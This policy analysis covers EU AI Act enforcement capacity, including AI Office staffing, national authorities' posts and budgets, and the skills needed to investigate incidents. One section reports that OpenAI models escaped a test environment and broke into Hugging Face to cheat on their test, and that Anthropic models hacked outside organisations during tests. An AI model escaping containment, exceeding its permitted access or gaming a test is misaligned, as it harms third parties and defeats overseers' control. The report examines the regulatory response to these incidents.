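On paper, the panel more than doubles the number of experts available to the AI safety unit, which had 36 people in late July according to Stan and 38 according to a Commission official. Outside experts have also done a large share of the work before. The Tech Policy Press commentary credits much of the Code of Practice's adoption to its vice-chairs, who brought practical expertise and worked "countless hours" on it. For the same reason, the commentary called for the panel to include people in their twenties and thirties who work on advanced models.

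If each of the panel's 60 members works ten days a year for it, they provide 600 days in total, or only three full-time equivalents at 200 working days each. A single task with three experts at ten days each takes 240 hours, which is 12% of the 2,000 hours assumed earlier for a full inquiry, so others would have to do the rest. Members may give more time, but they would have to give several times more before the panel could replace even a small team.

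Advice also takes up staff time. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat. Their staff check conflicts of interest, process requests and arrange secure access to documents. In an inquiry, someone must also explain the case to the experts, run the tests they suggest and turn their answers into evidence that a court would accept. Petropoulos and Reddel point out that the UK institute had Bengio on its advisory board, but within three months of its founding it had also hired staff with over 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies.

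The case for in-house specialists is therefore stronger for incident reports. The panel can improve an investigation that the AI Office is able to run, and the office probably has enough technical staff to use the panel's advice, since most of the safety unit has a technical background. An authority without a technologist would benefit much less. It might struggle even to write a request for the panel's help, which must explain exactly what help it needs and why.

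## How the AI Office responded when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

The AI Office's first major incidents became public just before it could compel companies to answer questions. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test they were taking, as Stan reported. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, according to Fortune (2026).

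By 6 December, the AI Office had questioned both companies but had not opened a formal investigation of either. Slow progress could reflect a lack of staff, but also unclear law, powers that were still new, or political caution.

### July: incidents before powers

In July, makers of systemic-risk models already had to report serious incidents, but the AI Office could not yet force them to provide more information. OpenAI notified the office of the Hugging Face break-in, and Euractiv treats the notification as a formal incident report. There is no public record of a formal report from Anthropic. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily.

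The Commission at first did little in public. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in had been "silence". On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The officials were describing good practice and did not accuse either company of breaking the law.

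This mild tone matched the AI Office's general approach at the time. A Commission official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* also describes the office's supervision before August as very cooperative. Mätzler saw that supervision from the companies' side, as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

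### August and September: the first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August. Besides demanding information and access to models, it can now order a company to reduce a risk, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

On 24 August, 22 days later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, the requests went to providers of general-purpose AI models, and those with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week but did not name the companies.

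These requests appear to have been a general check on the industry rather than an inquiry into the break-ins, since they also covered copyright. But the incidents probably influenced some of the questions. Virkkunen later said that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

The AI Office also opened new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. These could alert the office to incidents that a model's maker fails to report, but the office's staff also have to read every submission.

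In September, the office also had to deal with the German wiki and RubyGems incidents. The Commission said on 7 September that it had received a report on the wiki incident, but did not disclose which article of the Act it fell under (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Hennis doubts that the Act required a report, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account identified a breach of fundamental rights law.

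OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and Euractiv suggested that the company might be reading its duty to report rather narrowly. Yet OpenAI apparently did report the wiki incident, which probably fell below the legal threshold and may have been less serious than RubyGems.

That month, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. OpenAI had meanwhile disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

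### October to December: questions, then plans for an investigation

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had read the documents the companies had volunteered and judged them insufficient. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

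The Commission had not started formal proceedings, although some headlines described its response as an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) used the word on 14 October, and it was right in the everyday sense, because officials were trying to find out what had happened.

In late November, Uuk summarised a report saying that the Commission had asked both companies for "additional information". This may have been a second round of questions or a later account of the October questions. A second round would suggest that the first answers were incomplete.

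On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's 6 December summary of the Bloomberg article, they could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation, order, model evaluation or fine in connection with the break-ins.

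### Does the exemption for research cover an escaped agent?

The break-ins happened during tests, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. The Commission may therefore have no legal basis for punishing them.

Several legal experts took that view in October, according to Stanciuc. On their reading, a test still counts as a test even if the developer's security fails. The exemption would mean little if it protected a company only when its experiments went well. Under this interpretation, OpenAI would not have broken the AI Act, though Hugging Face could still sue or go to the police.

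Under the other reading, the Commission would penalise the company for poor precautions and use the break-in as evidence. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it requires makers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Herbosch also argues that the Hugging Face break-in fell within the duty to report.

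Supporters of the wider reading might also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This argument is weaker because the phrase most naturally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, such as testing a driving system on a public road. OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

The Commission's case depends largely on which models were involved and whether they were already on the market. OpenAI has blamed the Hugging Face break-in mainly on an unreleased research model, but Stan identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. If Sol was on the market by then, OpenAI already had duties for it under Article 55, and further tests of it were not tests "before release". The exemption would be a better defence for the research model. The same question arises for each of the Claude models that entered outside systems,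 so the Commission could have a good case against one company and a poor one against the other.

OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office doesn't settle the dispute. Under the Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious company might therefore report an incident it believes is exempt.

The July break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines under these rules, so a company could argue that it should not be fined for them. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company's failure to assess risks continued after that date. Either kind of fine could be challenged in the EU's courts, so officials have good reason to establish the facts first.

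### What held the office up

The dates show where the time went, though not always why.

| Period | Length | Most likely reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face disclosure to the start of enforcement powers | Less than 2 weeks | No power to compel answers |
| 2 August to 24 August | 22 days | Preparation of the first requests |
| 24 August to 9 October | 46 days | Unclear |
| 9 October to 6 December | 58 days | Time for the companies to reply and for officials to assess the replies |

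#### New powers

The AI Office's lack of powers explains why it took no formal action in July, but explains little of what happened afterwards. Three weeks is a short time to send a first round of legal requests to companies around the world, especially in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday. Someone must have drafted the questions before the powers took effect or very soon afterwards.

The change from cooperation to enforcement may still have caused some delay in the autumn. The office first relied on documents the companies had volunteered, and made formal demands about the incidents only after finding those documents inadequate. An authority with established procedures might have sent a formal demand at once, though reading the voluntary documents first may have helped officials ask better questions.

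#### Unclear law

The dispute over the exemption is probably the best explanation for caution about opening formal proceedings, because it is well documented and affects whether the Commission can win a case. It is a weaker explanation for the wait for information, because the Commission sent its October questions while the dispute was still unresolved.

More lawyers could analyse the exemption faster, but the text would still be unclear, and an office of 300 people would face the same risk of losing in court. Lawmakers could remove much of that risk by amending the Act to cover dangerous tests, or by confirming that it doesn't cover them.

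#### Too few staff

The New York Times found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk's summary. This is the most direct claim that a staff shortage slowed enforcement, and it is serious evidence, but it concerns enforcement in general. It doesn't show that a lack of staff delayed any particular step in the OpenAI or Anthropic inquiries.

The office's workload that autumn makes a staff shortage plausible. It was dealing with replies to its general requests, copyright, the wiki, RubyGems and the break-ins at the same time. If each company's case needed the 2,000 hours assumed earlier for a full inquiry, finishing both in the eight weeks after 9 October would have taken 12 or 13 people working full-time, about a third of the safety unit. The office would have had to put other work aside to free that many people.

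Eight weeks without a decision is weak evidence of a staff shortage. By the same calculation, five people working full time on a single inquiry would need ten weeks, and the companies needed some of the eight weeks to write their answers. The 46-day gap between the first requests and the reported October questions is stronger evidence. The AI Office could have had too few technologists to read the voluntary documents, but the gap could also be due to a long argument among lawyers about the exemption.

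#### Political caution

The Commission had political reasons to hesitate. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another EU law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". OpenAI and Anthropic are also American companies. The New York Times reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, partly because acting alone could harm the EU economically and geopolitically.

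The Google fine is also evidence against this explanation. The Commission penalised a much larger American company in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, despite the likely reaction in Washington. If it was more careful with AI companies, that may have been because the law was untested.

Bloomberg's report came about a month after the US midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The EU hoped that a weakened Trump would make a global AI agreement easier to reach, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. The Commission may therefore have waited for the elections, but the timing could also reflect the AI Office's work on the cases, since it sent questions in October and had replies to read by December. No public account describes an official delaying either case for political reasons.

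#### Delays by the companies

Some of the lost time was not the AI Office's fault. OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before the company spoke publicly about it, according to a Reuters report that Hennis cites. The RubyGems activity dated from May but became public only in September. A larger staff can't assess a report it hasn't received, but it could search for incidents itself instead of waiting for companies or outside researchers to reveal them.

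### The critics and the Commission's answers

According to Uuk, Voss, who has long wanted a larger AI Office, had a different complaint after the break-ins: the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast-changing developments. This was not routine criticism, because Voss is an ally of von der Leyen and belongs to her party.

Voss's complaint would still apply even if the office hired everyone it has asked for. If each formal step needs approval from several levels of the Commission, extra technologists would finish their analysis sooner but still have to wait for that approval. Voss didn't show that this happened with OpenAI or Anthropic, at least in the remarks that Uuk summarised, but the suspicion is reasonable because the office is not legally separate from the Commission.

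The New York Times described the AI Act as a former blueprint that had become a cautionary tale, and said that fears about competitiveness were slowing its implementation. It also reported that the Hugging Face break-in fell into what Uuk called a "murky area" for enforcement because of the exemption. Its investigation supports two explanations, too few staff and unclear law, but doesn't establish how much each contributed.

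Virkkunen has responded mainly by pointing to the AI Office's work. According to Bot Mutiny, she said in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the office had "started enforcing these rules" and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. At another conference that autumn, she called the Act a strong basis for handling the new risks and asked for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. She has also argued that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, which is why the EU wants an agreement through bodies such as the G7.

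These answers rebut the charge that the Commission did nothing, but not the complaint about working methods. Cooperation with other countries will not soon supply the AI Office with investigators.

In November, the research and campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to go further. In an open letter joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, they called on the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their own models, such as safety test results. This second demand has the clearest consequences for staffing, because a lawyer can notice that a company hasn't answered a question, but only a technologist with access to the model can find out whether an answer is true.

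### How much one episode can reveal

The office's handling of the break-ins is good evidence that it can carry out the early steps of an inquiry. It sent formal requests within weeks, recognised that the companies' voluntary documents were inadequate and pursued several incidents at once. An authority with no technical staff would have struggled to see that the documents were inadequate, because a polished technical document can look complete to someone who doesn't know what it should contain.

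The office has not yet publicly evaluated any of the models involved, challenged a company's explanation with its own findings or defended a decision in court. These later steps need the most specialist work, so the office's success with letters and questions is weak evidence that it can carry them out.

The AI Office cannot be legally late in responding to a report on a model, because it has no deadline. Touzet offered an informal standard in July, when she predicted that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". Six months from 2 August is 2 February 2027, so investigations opened in December or January would still fall within that period.

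The break-ins were also unusual. They involved two of the world's best-known AI companies, drew wide press coverage and came with public accounts from the companies, so senior officials had strong reason to give them priority. A brief report about a less famous model, arriving in the same week as 30 others, would be a much better test of the office's triage.

The Commission could make the episode more informative by publishing when each report arrived, when each company answered, and how many technologists and lawyers worked on the replies. It would suggest a staff shortage if two people spent the autumn reading thousands of pages. If a dozen people had finished by early November and the file then waited for a legal opinion or a political decision, hiring more staff to read the replies would have made little difference.

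## Posts and budgets of national authorities

The public knows far less about national authorities' staff than about the AI Office's. Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to give its authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and suitable infrastructure. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, each authority must also have enough staff "permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant law.

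The article sets no minimum staff or budget, so each government decides what is adequate. If a government claimed that three people were enough, the Commission would struggle to prove otherwise without knowing how many reports they had to handle. The main check is the governments' own assessment. They must review their authorities' needs every year, and every two years they must report to the Commission on money and staff and say whether they consider these adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where representatives of the same governments can discuss them and make recommendations.

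### The first resource reports

The member states' first reports were due by 2 August 2025. On 25 June, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department that contains the AI Office, wrote to remind them. The letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, has an annex with detailed questions about which authorities each country had chosen and what powers they had. It has one sentence on resources, which repeats the wording of Article 70. Viola didn't ask countries to count staff in full-time equivalents or to list new posts separately from existing ones, so the replies could have been impossible to compare even if all 27 were complete.

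It is unconfirmed whether any government filed its report on time. None of the reports appears to be public, and Article 70 doesn't require governments or the Commission to publish them. Many governments may have had little to report, because a government can't describe the staff of an authority it hasn't chosen. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national plans, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reported in June 2026 on a meeting where the AI Board was still discussing progress in setting up market surveillance authorities.

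The next reports are due by 2 August 2027, four months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply. The Commission could make them more useful by sending governments a common form with fields for posts planned, posts filled and money set aside for AI work.

### How many countries have designated their authorities

At least ten of the 27 member states had designated their main authorities by late 2026, more than a year after the deadline. On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute's tracker showed nine states with both of the authorities that Article 70 requires: a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test products. The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia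 and Greece had neither.

Germany joined the first group in July, when its Federal Network Agency announced its new role in a press release, *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). The count of ten is a minimum, because other countries may have finished since June. Poland's lower house, for example, passed its law on 11 June and sent it to the upper house.

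Other counts differ widely. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a national contact point for only eight countries, three of which were still awaiting a final national decision. The list was out of date, since it omitted Denmark and Finland, whose laws were already in force. The law firm CMS wrote in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that every member state had complied. CMS included the inspectors who already check 38 categories of product, such as toys and lifts, and its examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Many of these bodies may one day have to examine a product with AI in it, but their existence doesn't mean that their governments have given them the staff to do so.

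The Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to court through an infringement procedure. It is unconfirmed whether it has started any over AI authorities. A similar case suggests that the Commission may be slow to act. On 19 November 2026 it sent first warning letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to designate authorities under the EU's deforestation law, or to notify it of them, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). That deadline had passed in December 2023. The same delay under the AI Act would put the first letters in mid-2028, after incident reports can start to arrive.

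During the negotiations on the AI Omnibus, Germany suggested a later deadline for setting up national supervision, or a pause before any infringement case. In comments from March 2026, Ireland asked for further consideration of the idea, but the Article 70 deadline of August 2025 stayed in the law.

### Eight countries compared

The eight countries below include the EU's largest members, one of its smallest and one of the latest. Each country's legal position comes from the tracker as of June 2026, except for Germany and Ireland, whose laws took effect in July.

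| Country | Main authority for AI | Legal position | Other authorities involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Law in force | Financial supervisor, product inspectors, state authorities |
| Spain | AESIA, a specialised AI agency | Agency created in 2023, main law still a draft | Several sector regulators |
| Netherlands | Data Protection Authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate | Draft law of April 2026 | Ten authorities in total |
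| Ireland | AI Office of Ireland | Law in force | 15 existing bodies designated in 2025 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Law in force since October 2025 | Financial regulators |
| France | Competition, consumer affairs and anti-fraud directorate | Draft law | Existing product regulators |
| Malta | Malta Digital Innovation Authority | Designated | Data protection commissioner |
| Greece | None | Draft law expected | None |

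Germany is the only one of the eight countries with a confirmed official plan for the posts and money that AI supervision will need. As of early December 2026, the other seven have no confirmed official figures for posts planned, posts filled or an annual budget for AI Act work. They may still have staff, since AESIA has existed for three years and the Dutch and Italian authorities are established bodies that can move people between tasks. But anyone judging whether these seven countries could handle an incident report has to rely on their organisation charts.

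Ireland's position changed most during 2026. At the end of July, the government set up the AI Office of Ireland (a national body, separate from the Commission's AI Office) and appointed Paul Byrne as its first chief executive. According to McCann FitzGerald, the office will be the contact point for the Commission and the public and give other Irish authorities central access to technical expertise. The office has about 16 months from its opening to recruit staff before the first mandatory reports.

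### Germany's planned posts

The German figures come from the government's bill of March 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), and a report of 10 June by members of the parliament's budget committee, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026). The report updates the costs after late changes to the bill. It estimates that the Federal Network Agency needs 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts.

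| Federal authority | Posts planned | Annual cost, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 45.0 | 13.1 |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| Central Office for IT in the Security Sector | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 75.6 | 19.1 |

All these figures date from June 2026 except the commissioner's 4.6 posts, which are in the March bill. About half of the Federal Network Agency's €13.1 million would pay for running costs such as IT systems and a regulatory sandbox, not staff. There appears to be no public count of the posts the agency has filled.

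Only some of the agency's staff would work on incidents. The March bill, which had 43 posts for the agency instead of 45, estimates the working time for each task in minutes, with 96,000 minutes (1,600 hours) corresponding to one post. Market surveillance gets 17.8 posts, complaints 5.8, the approval of product tests in real-world conditions also 5.8, coordination of the other authorities 4.0, and the sandbox 3.3. Incident reports are not listed separately and presumably belong to market surveillance. The 100 reports and three full inquiries in the earlier worked example, which needed 5.75 full-time equivalents, would take up almost a third of the 17.8 market surveillance posts.

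By the same conversion, authorities outside the table would need many more staff. The financial supervisor, BaFin, would need about 20 full-time equivalents, and the federal anti-discrimination agency 2.5. Germany's 16 states, whose inspectors check most ordinary products, would need about 231. The plan totals roughly 329 full-time equivalents, including 45 at the Federal Network Agency. The number for the states is the least certain, because the government extrapolated it from a survey of states that carry out 76.5% of all state market surveillance.

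None of this money is guaranteed. According to Schäfer and colleagues, the ministries are supposed to offset the additional federal posts and costs within their own budgets, and lawmakers will settle the details in each year's budget negotiations. The states' €33.1 million a year is likewise an estimate of the work's cost rather than a grant. The estimate would still include a state that added AI to its inspectors' duties without hiring anyone.

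An earlier draft of the law put the Federal Network Agency's specialist staff at 99.7 posts, nearly three times the final figure of 35.2. The planned tasks may have differed, but a change that large suggests that the final figure is a rough guess. The German government says in the bill that many authorities found it hard to estimate their workload because they had no comparable procedures to go by. It plans to evaluate the law later and adjust the number of posts if necessary.

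In July, after the Bundesrat (the chamber that represents the German states) had cleared the law, *KI-MIG*, by the testing industry association TÜV-Verband, called for Germany to build up supervisory capacity quickly. The association's members sell product testing, so they gain from strict supervision, but a slow start would also leave them without an authority to answer their questions.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

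Even if every country published a staffing figure, the figures would measure different things. Germany's 45 posts are additions to a large regulator that also oversees energy, telecommunications and railways. Spain created AESIA for AI, so a total for AESIA would cover the entire agency, including its director and press officer. A total for the Dutch Data Protection Authority would count mostly people who work on privacy.

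The way a country divides the work causes a bigger distortion in staffing figures. Suppose each of the 15 Irish bodies designated in 2025 gave half of one employee's time to AI. Ireland would count 7.5 full-time equivalents but have nobody working on AI full time. A single agency with 7.5 posts could hire a security specialist, a statistician and a lawyer and have them work on the same case. One advantage of the Irish arrangement is that the body supervising medical devices already knows how hospitals use them, which a new AI agency would have to learn.

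Researchers don't agree on which countries have chosen which model. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classes 67% of 30 European countries as distributed and 26.7% as centralised, with the rest undecided. It counts the Netherlands and Germany as centralised, yet the Dutch draft law involves ten authorities, and the German plan assigns about 70% of the working time to the states. The paper's database has 41 market surveillance authorities for all 30 countries, while Ireland, the Netherlands and Latvia alone have designated or proposed at least 37. The database probably covers mainly the lead authorities, which is a sensible way to map who is in charge but shows little about who will do the work.

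Germany's government rejected a single central authority for all AI, mainly because setting one up would have taken too long. It also rejected supervision by the states alone, because companies need the same interpretation of the law everywhere. It argued that AI specialists are scarce and that authorities would compete for them if each built its own team. That argument counts against the government's own plan, which leaves most product supervision with the states. In March 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the states, asked for the Federal Network Agency to take over responsibility for AI in products that existing authorities supervise, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). The states' estimated costs were the same in June as in March, so lawmakers apparently didn't agree to the request.

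The grade of the posts also matters. The German plan assigns 73% of the Federal Network Agency's market surveillance time to the higher civil service, which normally requires a master's degree, compared with 14% of the states' time. Comparing headcounts treats a lower-grade inspector, who may be excellent at checking machinery, as equivalent to a machine learning specialist.

The German estimate leaves out some work that follows directly from EU law rather than from the national act, including tasks connected with high-risk systems. Another government might include that work and publish a higher estimate while planning to employ the same number of people.

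### Posts per million inhabitants

Population is a fair starting point for comparing national authorities, because reports go to the country where the harm occurred, and AI systems can harm more people in a more populous country.

Germany has about 83.5 million inhabitants, so the Federal Network Agency's 45 posts come to 0.54 per million, and the 329 full-time equivalents for all German authorities come to 3.9 per million. Germany's rate on the same date therefore varies by a factor of seven, depending on who counts as AI staff. The table applies both rates to other countries to show how many staff they would have if they matched Germany, not how many they actually have.

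| Country | Inhabitants, millions | Posts at the Federal Network Agency's rate | Posts at the rate for all German authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.5 | 45 | 329 |
| Spain | 49 | 26 | 193 |
| Netherlands | 18 | 10 | 71 |
| Ireland | 5.4 | 3 | 21 |
| Malta | 0.57 | 0.3 | 2 |

A small country can spend more per head than Germany and still have a weaker authority, as Malta's row shows. At the lower German rate, Malta would have about 490 working hours a year for all its AI supervision, so one full inquiry of 2,000 hours would take about four years. Testing a hiring tool is as hard in Malta as in Germany. To employ the eight people needed for basic cover of incident work, Malta would need 14 posts per million inhabitants, more than three times the higher German rate.

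The ratio also does not show whether the posts are filled, or how much of their time staff spend on sandboxes, advice for companies and complaints. It does not account for how much AI a country uses either. A country where most large employers use software to rank job applicants will probably have more incidents than one of the same size where few do.

### What uneven funding means for a report

A company must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, even if another country's authority is better equipped. If a hiring tool penalises mothers in Malta, the report goes to the Maltese authority, which has the same seven days to take appropriate measures as a German authority with many times the staff. Victims in Malta may get a very different investigation from victims in Germany, although the AI Act gives them the same rights.

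Differences in staffing matter most when a fault first appears in a country with a weakly staffed authority. An authority without a technologist may accept the provider's explanation, close the file and leave the product on sale in the other 26 countries. It must notify the Commission, but a short notice won't reveal a fault that the authority missed. The case also stays with that authority. If the same tool causes harm in Germany and Malta at once, Maltese officials are better placed than if the harm appeared only in Malta, because they can ask their German colleagues what they found before deciding on anything beyond urgent measures.

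The EU has some ways to compensate when a national authority is short of staff. The European Commission says national authorities can propose joint investigations with it. According to CMS, an authority that restricts a product informs the other countries and the Commission. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. Other countries can therefore benefit from a good investigation, but only after some authority has carried one out, and their own authorities still need staff to judge whether to object.

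A country with no designated authority is even worse off. Existing inspectors are responsible by default for toys and lifts that contain AI, so a report about one would probably reach someone, but hiring software has no such inspectors. If Greece still had no authority in December 2027, a company whose tool discriminated against applicants in Athens would have a legal duty to report it but no obvious place to send the report. The company might write to a ministry, which would have no clear power to act. The Greek equality body might get involved, but because of a complaint rather than through Article 73.

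Spain should be better placed to handle this kind of case. According to CMS, the Spanish draft law makes AESIA responsible for the first five of the AI Act's eight high-risk areas, including employment. If Spain passes the law in time, the report on the supermarket chain's hiring tool in the earlier hypothetical would go to a specialised agency. A report about software that police or courts use would go to a different authority.

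### The governments' case for starting small

Governments have reasonable arguments for not hiring large teams in 2026. The best is that national authorities can't yet receive mandatory reports on high-risk systems. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) noted in March, when the postponement of the high-risk rules was still a proposal, that it would give member states more time to prepare. A specialist hired in 2026 to analyse these reports would receive none for at least a year, which makes finance ministries reluctant to fund the post.

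The postponed rules are only part of the work of national authorities, which already have to enforce the bans and transparency duties for most AI systems. On 3 August the European Commission said that effective enforcement would depend partly on governments giving these authorities adequate resources. Using the postponement to justify late staffing is also slightly circular, because lawmakers postponed the rules partly because national supervisors were late to be set up. Recruitment also takes time, and a country that starts advertising posts in the autumn of 2027 will still be interviewing when the first report arrives.

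Reusing existing inspectors makes more sense for some products than for others. Germany's government wanted to keep their sector knowledge and to spare companies a second authority for the same machine. If an industrial robot injures a worker, an experienced machinery inspector may find the cause faster than an AI specialist with no factory experience. Reuse still adds costs, and the German bill puts the states' additional market surveillance at €26.1 million a year, about half of it for equipment and other non-staff costs. For stand-alone software such as hiring tools, there may be no inspectors to reuse, which is why Germany made the Federal Network Agency responsible for such systems.

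Governments can also point out that national authorities will probably receive few reports in 2028. Many systems already on sale can stay outside the reporting duty, reports on some others will go to the AI Office, and companies may take a while to learn what they have to report, as often happens with a new duty. However, nobody has published a forecast of the number of reports, and a single serious incident could occupy a small authority for months.

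A low average therefore justifies hiring few people for triage, but an authority still needs someone who can run an inquiry. The cheapest sensible plan for a small country is probably a core team of two or three people who start work before December 2027, with money set aside for outside experts and a written agreement with a larger neighbour. Germany's planned evaluation of its law is a good idea for the same reason, provided that the budget can grow if the evaluation shows a need. Article 70 already requires every government to assess its authorities' needs each year. If governments published the results, citizens of countries such as Malta and Greece could find out how many people would read an incident report there.

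## AI skills in national authorities and how they borrow expertise

A country can fill every post it has planned and still have nobody who can find out why an AI system failed. The staff whom Article 70(3) requires authorities to have "permanently available" must understand the first six subjects below in depth and have knowledge of the seventh, according to the AI Act Service Desk:

- AI technologies;
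- data and data computing;
- personal data protection;
- cybersecurity;
- fundamental rights;
- risks to health and safety;
- existing standards and legal requirements.

No single employee has to know all this. It is less clear whether each authority must cover the whole list itself or can share specialists with other authorities in the same country.

Most authorities start with only some of the skills on the list because they already do another job. The European Commission's *Article 74* by default assigns AI in a regulated product to the authority that already inspects that product, and AI in banking to the financial supervisor. For AI that police, border guards or courts use, governments must choose the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. Product inspectors are likely to know a lot about safety but little about machine learning, and data protection lawyers may never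 have tested a product.

### A fault that an experienced inspector can miss

Suppose clinics use software that examines photographs of moles and picks out patients who may have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Several patients with dark skin turn out to have melanomas that the software missed. The case goes to an inspector who has checked medical devices for 20 years. (Under the AI Act, the maker would have to report it only if it breached fundamental rights law, for example through discrimination, and not before August 2028.)

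The inspector would probably begin with the usual checks. According to *Market surveillance*, a page from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), an AI market surveillance authority checks samples of products and technical documents such as declarations of conformity. Sampling works well for a faulty batch of syringes, because a few syringes can reveal the defect. But every copy of the melanoma software is identical and works as the documents describe. The documents include a test on 1,000 photographs of confirmed melanomas.

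| Patients | Photographs | Melanomas found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Darker skin | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| All | 1,000 | 902 | 90% |

The maker correctly advertises a 90% detection rate. If its report contains only the bottom row, the inspector has no obvious reason to object. A data analyst would ask for the results by skin colour and notice both the gap and the small number of photographs behind it. With 50 photographs, the true rate for darker skin could plausibly be between about 42% and 70%, but even 70% is far below 92%.

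The gap has at least two possible causes. The model may have learned from too few photographs of dark skin, or a step that adjusts each photograph's brightness may remove contrast before the image reaches the model. A technologist can switch off the brightness step and run the same 50 photographs again. If the software now finds most of the melanomas, a small repair may be enough. If it doesn't, the maker probably has to collect more photographs and retrain the model. An inspector who doesn't know to run this test might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the doctors relied too heavily on the software, but miss the fault in the software itself.

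The inspector has the legal power to investigate further. Article 74 gives authorities full access, remotely where appropriate, to the data that a provider used to train and test a high-risk AI system. They can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have already tried other tests. The inspector might find the brightness step in the code, but not what the model had learned from its photographs.

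The preamble to the European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI. The AI Omnibus moved machinery largely out of the AI Act, but machinery inspectors will still need AI skills because the Commission must add matching requirements, including rules on serious incidents, to machinery law. Those requirements must apply by August 2028.

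### What is known about existing skills

Nobody outside the authorities knows how many of them could run the melanoma test. It is unconfirmed whether any survey or national audit office review has covered the AI skills of market surveillance authorities, or whether any government has published a count of its technical specialists. The evidence below consists of general claims and figures that do not measure skills.

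The European Commission could have collected better evidence through Viola's June 2025 letter to governments. Viola asked how they had equipped their notifying authorities with enough competent staff, including experts in information technology, AI and law, but did not ask this about market surveillance authorities, which will receive the incident reports. Article 70(3) would have justified asking about both.

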